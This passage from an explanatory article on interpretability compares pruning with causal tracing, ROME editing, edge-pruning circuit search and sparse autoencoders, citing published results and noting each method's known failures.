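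Pruning wrongly attributed the choice of name to neurons, although attention heads make that choice. It would also have dismissed the three name movers, because other heads compensate when they are removed. An experimenter could correct the first error by copying the intact model's MLP outputs into the inverted model at the positions of the names. If the name movers then attended to "Mary" again, that would show that the missing neurons had been supplying information to the circuit rather than choosing the name.

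## Pruning compared with causal tracing, circuit search and sparse autoencoders

Comparison with the published circuit in GPT-2 small revealed errors in a pruning map, but methods that inspect a model's computation more directly also produce errors. Like pruning, they need a control that tests whether intervening on the chosen part has an effect that the same intervention elsewhere does not.

### Causal tracing

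Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where a model recalls a fact. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" so that the model would probably no longer answer "Seattle". They then repeated the noisy run, but at one token and one layer they restored the vector from the run without noise.

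The size of the recovery is called the indirect effect:

indirect effect = P("Seattle") in the restored run − P("Seattle") in the corrupted run

If the answer's probability is 0.01 in the corrupted run and 0.31 in the restored run, the effect is 0.30. A large effect means the restored vector carries enough information to recover much of that probability. Tracing is therefore closer to a test of sufficiency than of necessity.

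Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. *Circuit-Diff* reproduces the MLP traces on Gemma 2 2B by restoring windows of ten neighbouring layers, so its traces identify a band of layers, not a single one.

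Meng and colleagues also restored clean vectors while keeping the MLP outputs at the subject's last token corrupted. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring higher layers helped about as much as before. They inferred that middle-layer MLPs detect the subject and add its properties to the residual stream, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact equally well.

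To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats an MLP's last matrix, W, as a memory in which a key vector k, representing the subject, retrieves a value vector v. The edit makes the key retrieve a new value:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

C describes the keys that occur in ordinary text, which helps the edit avoid disturbing other memories. Λ is the vector that makes W_new · k equal the new value. Suppose W and C both have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), the key is (1, 0), and the new value is (0, 3). The edited matrix then has rows (0, 0) and (3, 1). It maps (1, 0) to (0, 3) and still maps (0, 1) to itself.

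On one set of questions, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited question alone is weak evidence about where the model stored the old answer.

### The traced layer hardly predicts the best layer to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing predicts which edits will work. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Many had their largest effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range of layers 4 to 9 that existing methods edit. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers and calculated

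rewrite score = (new probability of the false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

Raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, gives a score of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. Layer choice accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

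ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact. Across these conditions, the choice of layer accounted for 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. ROME's high success rate therefore cannot fully explain why tracing added so little.

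The result for erasing a fact is the most relevant to pruning, because pruning also removes something. Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them, so the problem is not limited to causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers and that a strong edit to one layer can override what the others contribute, as in the earlier example, where one layer replaces "Sydney" with "Canberra". On this view, tracing shows where the model carries factual information, and editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. This explanation is compatible with the conjecture that any middle MLP could store a fact, and it doesn't show that the traces are wrong.

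### Later results on tracing and editing

Later studies differ on how useful causal tracing is for choosing which layer to edit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work confirmed the weak relationship between tracing effects and editing success in more models, and it selects layers using gradients instead. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects.

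*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, causal tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Disabling MLPs identified the same location as tracing in both models. Therefore, even when two methods find that a model recalls facts in the same place, that place can be a poor guide to where to edit them.

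The favourable results come from comparing layers or word positions, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Tracing may find the right region on average but not the location of a particular fact. In one example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing located the Eiffel Tower's city at layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for a third wording. If the model stored the fact in one layer, rephrasing the prompt should not change the traced layer this much.

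A successful edit is also weak evidence that the behavior it changes is located where the edit was made. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best edit at each chosen location. In their example, the best edits at random locations could work as well as training the whole model.

A claim that knowledge is "located" in a component could therefore mean that information passes through it, that the model depends on it, or that changing it can change the answer. Pruning tests only whether the model depends on it. Researchers should compare the chosen location with others and repeat the test with different wordings, whichever meaning they intend.

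### Circuit search by pruning connections

Deleting an attention head cuts all of its connections at once, including ones that serve other purposes. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, consider this too coarse for explaining how a model computes something. They instead prune edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. Each edge has a mask z between 0 and 1:

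input to component i = Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ · yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) · ỹⱼ]

Here yⱼ is the output of an earlier component on the original prompt, and ỹⱼ is its output on a corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge, and a mask of 0 replaces yⱼ with ỹⱼ. If yⱼ is 4, ỹⱼ is 0 and the mask is 0.25, the edge passes on 1. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the masks to match the full model's output closely and bring the share of removed edges towards a target. After training, the researchers round every mask to 0 or 1.

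Bhaskar and colleagues compared this with two earlier methods on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. ACDC tests edges one at a time, while EAP estimates all their effects from gradients. Each method removed about 96.6% of the edges. A lower divergence means a closer match to the full model:

| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
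| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing randomly between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69, and only Edge Pruning found a circuit with a lower divergence. It also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers that researchers compiled from known programs. These circuits are a more complete reference than the one in GPT-2, although compiled models probably contain less redundancy than trained ones.

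The method also worked on CodeLlama 13B, using 32 high-end GPUs, for the task of evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and False". With written instructions, a circuit of 1,041 of the model's 3.87 million edges scored 79.3%, compared with 82.0% for the full model. With worked examples in the prompt, a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87.3%, compared with 89.3% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt.

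A retained edge can connect two complete MLPs, so these figures do not mean that the model needs only 0.04% of its weights. The circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about one prompt in ten. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a circuit that matches all of the full model's outputs can misrepresent how the model computes them.

### Keeping a circuit and deleting it

A circuit that can perform a task on its own may still be unnecessary, as in the redundant toy model, so researchers also need to delete it from the full model. *Circuit Condensation* applies both tests, after retraining each model to perform a task with fewer edges. On the Mary and John task, deleting the circuit reduced accuracy from 99% to 52%, close to chance, while deleting the same number of random edges left it at 98%.

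Yet in a typical circuit, only 2.5% to 15% of the edges, depending on the task, lowered accuracy by at least five percentage points when removed alone. A method that tests edges one at a time would therefore miss most of a circuit that the model needs as a whole.

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* also turns the sufficient parts into a separate model. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo start at GPT-2 small's last layer and work backwards. They replace each head or MLP with its average output and measure how much the model's predictions change. If the change is below a threshold, they permanently replace the component with a constant vector.

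These are the results when the method could remove both heads and MLPs. The share of parameters excludes the embedding and unembedding matrices, and the last column gives the share of heads from earlier manual studies that the extracted model kept:

| Task | Accuracy | Parameters removed | Known heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third letter of an acronym | 78.6% | 63.7% | 40.0% |
| Mary and John | 96.5% | 72.3% | 35.7% |
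| Choosing a later year | 99.8% | 82.8% | 25.0% |

When the method could remove only heads, accuracy was about 100% on all three tasks. One model for acronyms needed just two heads and all the MLPs.

The method doesn't train the model further, so the remaining parts must already have been enough to do these tasks. But the extracted models left out most of the heads that researchers had identified by hand. Some of those heads contribute little, and a constant can replace others. A small working model is therefore good evidence that its parts are sufficient for a task, but it doesn't fully explain what the original model does. The tasks are also narrow, with fixed prompt lengths and single-token answers.

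### Retraining a model to use fewer connections

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) changed the model to make its circuits easier to find. They gave every attention connection between two tokens a gate, then trained the model to minimise the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss close to its original level.

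After retraining, GPT-2 used only 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo 7B used 0.44%. GPT-2's loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50, and OLMo 7B's from 2.25 to about 2.29. GPT-2's input texts were 64 tokens long, so a typical head had no active connections at most positions.

On a task of copying a sequence of letters, explaining 90% of the model's preference for the right answer took 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and nine in the retrained one. Across the other tasks, the retrained models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention connections. Draye and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in attention is redundant.

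The experiment shows that a model can predict text almost as well with very few attention connections. But the smaller circuit describes only the retrained model, as with the networks that Michaud and colleagues trained with a sparsity penalty.

### Sparse autoencoders and rare features

If features overlap across neurons, as in superposition, deleting neurons or cutting edges cannot separate them cleanly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network used to look for the features directly. It learns to rebuild a model's activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, each representing a feature such as a topic or a type of phrase.

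Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, used sparse autoencoders to compare intact and pruned versions of three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They trained one dictionary of features on a middle layer of the intact model and another on the same layer after unstructured pruning. Each dictionary had eight times as many features as the layer's activation vector had entries, and represented each token with 64 of those features. A feature "survived" if it and a feature in the other dictionary were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

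They divided the intact model's features into five groups by how often they were active. Features in the rarest group survived much more often than those in the most common one:

| Model and pruning | Rarest fifth | Most common fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, smallest 30% of weights | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% with Wanda | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 50% with Wanda | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 30% with Wanda | 95.7% | 56.5% |

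Pruned models often lose specific details before general abilities, as they did in the smart-home experiments. We might expect the opposite if, as Borobia and colleagues conclude, pruning destroys general features and preserves specialised ones.

The study's feature-matching method could explain much of the pattern. When Borobia and colleagues trained two dictionaries on the same model with different random seeds, only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched. To compare intact and pruned models, they trained both dictionaries with the same seed, so both probably started from the same random directions. A rarely active feature receives few training updates and may stay near its starting direction in both dictionaries, however pruning has changed the model.

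The third row of the table supports this suspicion. Pruning raised that model's perplexity from 64 to about 34,000, yet nearly two thirds of its rarest features apparently survived. A useful control would be to train a dictionary with the same seed on a network with random weights. If its rare features also matched, the matches would be little evidence of what survived pruning.

Borobia and colleagues also switched off single features to see whether those that survived mattered more to the model's output. In intact Gemma 3, the average effect was 0.695 for the 100 best-matched features and 0.696 for the 100 worst-matched ones. However, the dictionary did not capture about 37% of the variation in the activations. If the researchers measured the effects against the untouched model's output, both averages may mostly reflect the dictionary's errors. The experiment therefore provides little evidence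 about which features the model relies on.

### Why one weight matrix is not enough

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) show mathematically why looking at one part of a network can mislead. They studied transformers that learn Dyck languages, which consist of bracket sequences where "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. People usually solve this task by remembering the open brackets and closing the most recent one first, so we might expect a model's attention to focus on the last unmatched open bracket.

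Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task even if it attends equally to all previous tokens. In their experiments, such models were over 99% accurate. Models that learned their own attention patterns were at least 97% accurate, but the patterns varied between random seeds almost as much as random patterns would.

They also show that, for any two small transformers that perform different tasks, a sufficiently large transformer with random weights can, with high probability, be pruned to closely imitate either one. Any chosen weight matrix can be identical in both pruned versions, so someone who saw only that matrix could not tell which task the network performs.

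This works because much of the large network can pass its input along, and the chosen matrix can be in that part. The theorem concerns unstructured pruning, and it shows that such networks exist but not that trained models often resemble them. Wen and colleagues add that the theorem does not contradict research on complete circuits.

Sensitivity maps partly avoid this problem because an experimenter removes a matrix and runs the whole model. However, the score still depends on the rest of the network.

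### The methods compared

| | Structured pruning | Causal tracing | Circuit search | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Does the model need this component for the task? | Where does restoring an activation bring back the answer? | Which connections are enough to reproduce the behaviour? | Which features make up an activation vector? |
| Resolution | Layers, heads, matrices or neurons | One token position and a band of layers | Single connections between components | Single directions within a layer |
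| Cost | One evaluation per component, repeated after each deletion if iterative | One run for each token and layer of every prompt | With Edge Pruning, under an hour on one GPU for GPT-2 small, but 32 GPUs for a 13-billion-parameter model | Training a dictionary for each layer studied |
| Main assumption | The damage reflects the missing component, not the network's reaction | The noise removes information about the subject without causing other disruption | The corrupted prompt changes only the information under study | A few directions can describe each vector |
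| Known failure | It can miss components that have backups | It hardly predicts which layer is best to edit for a given fact | A sufficient circuit can leave out parts that the full model uses | The features change with the random seed |
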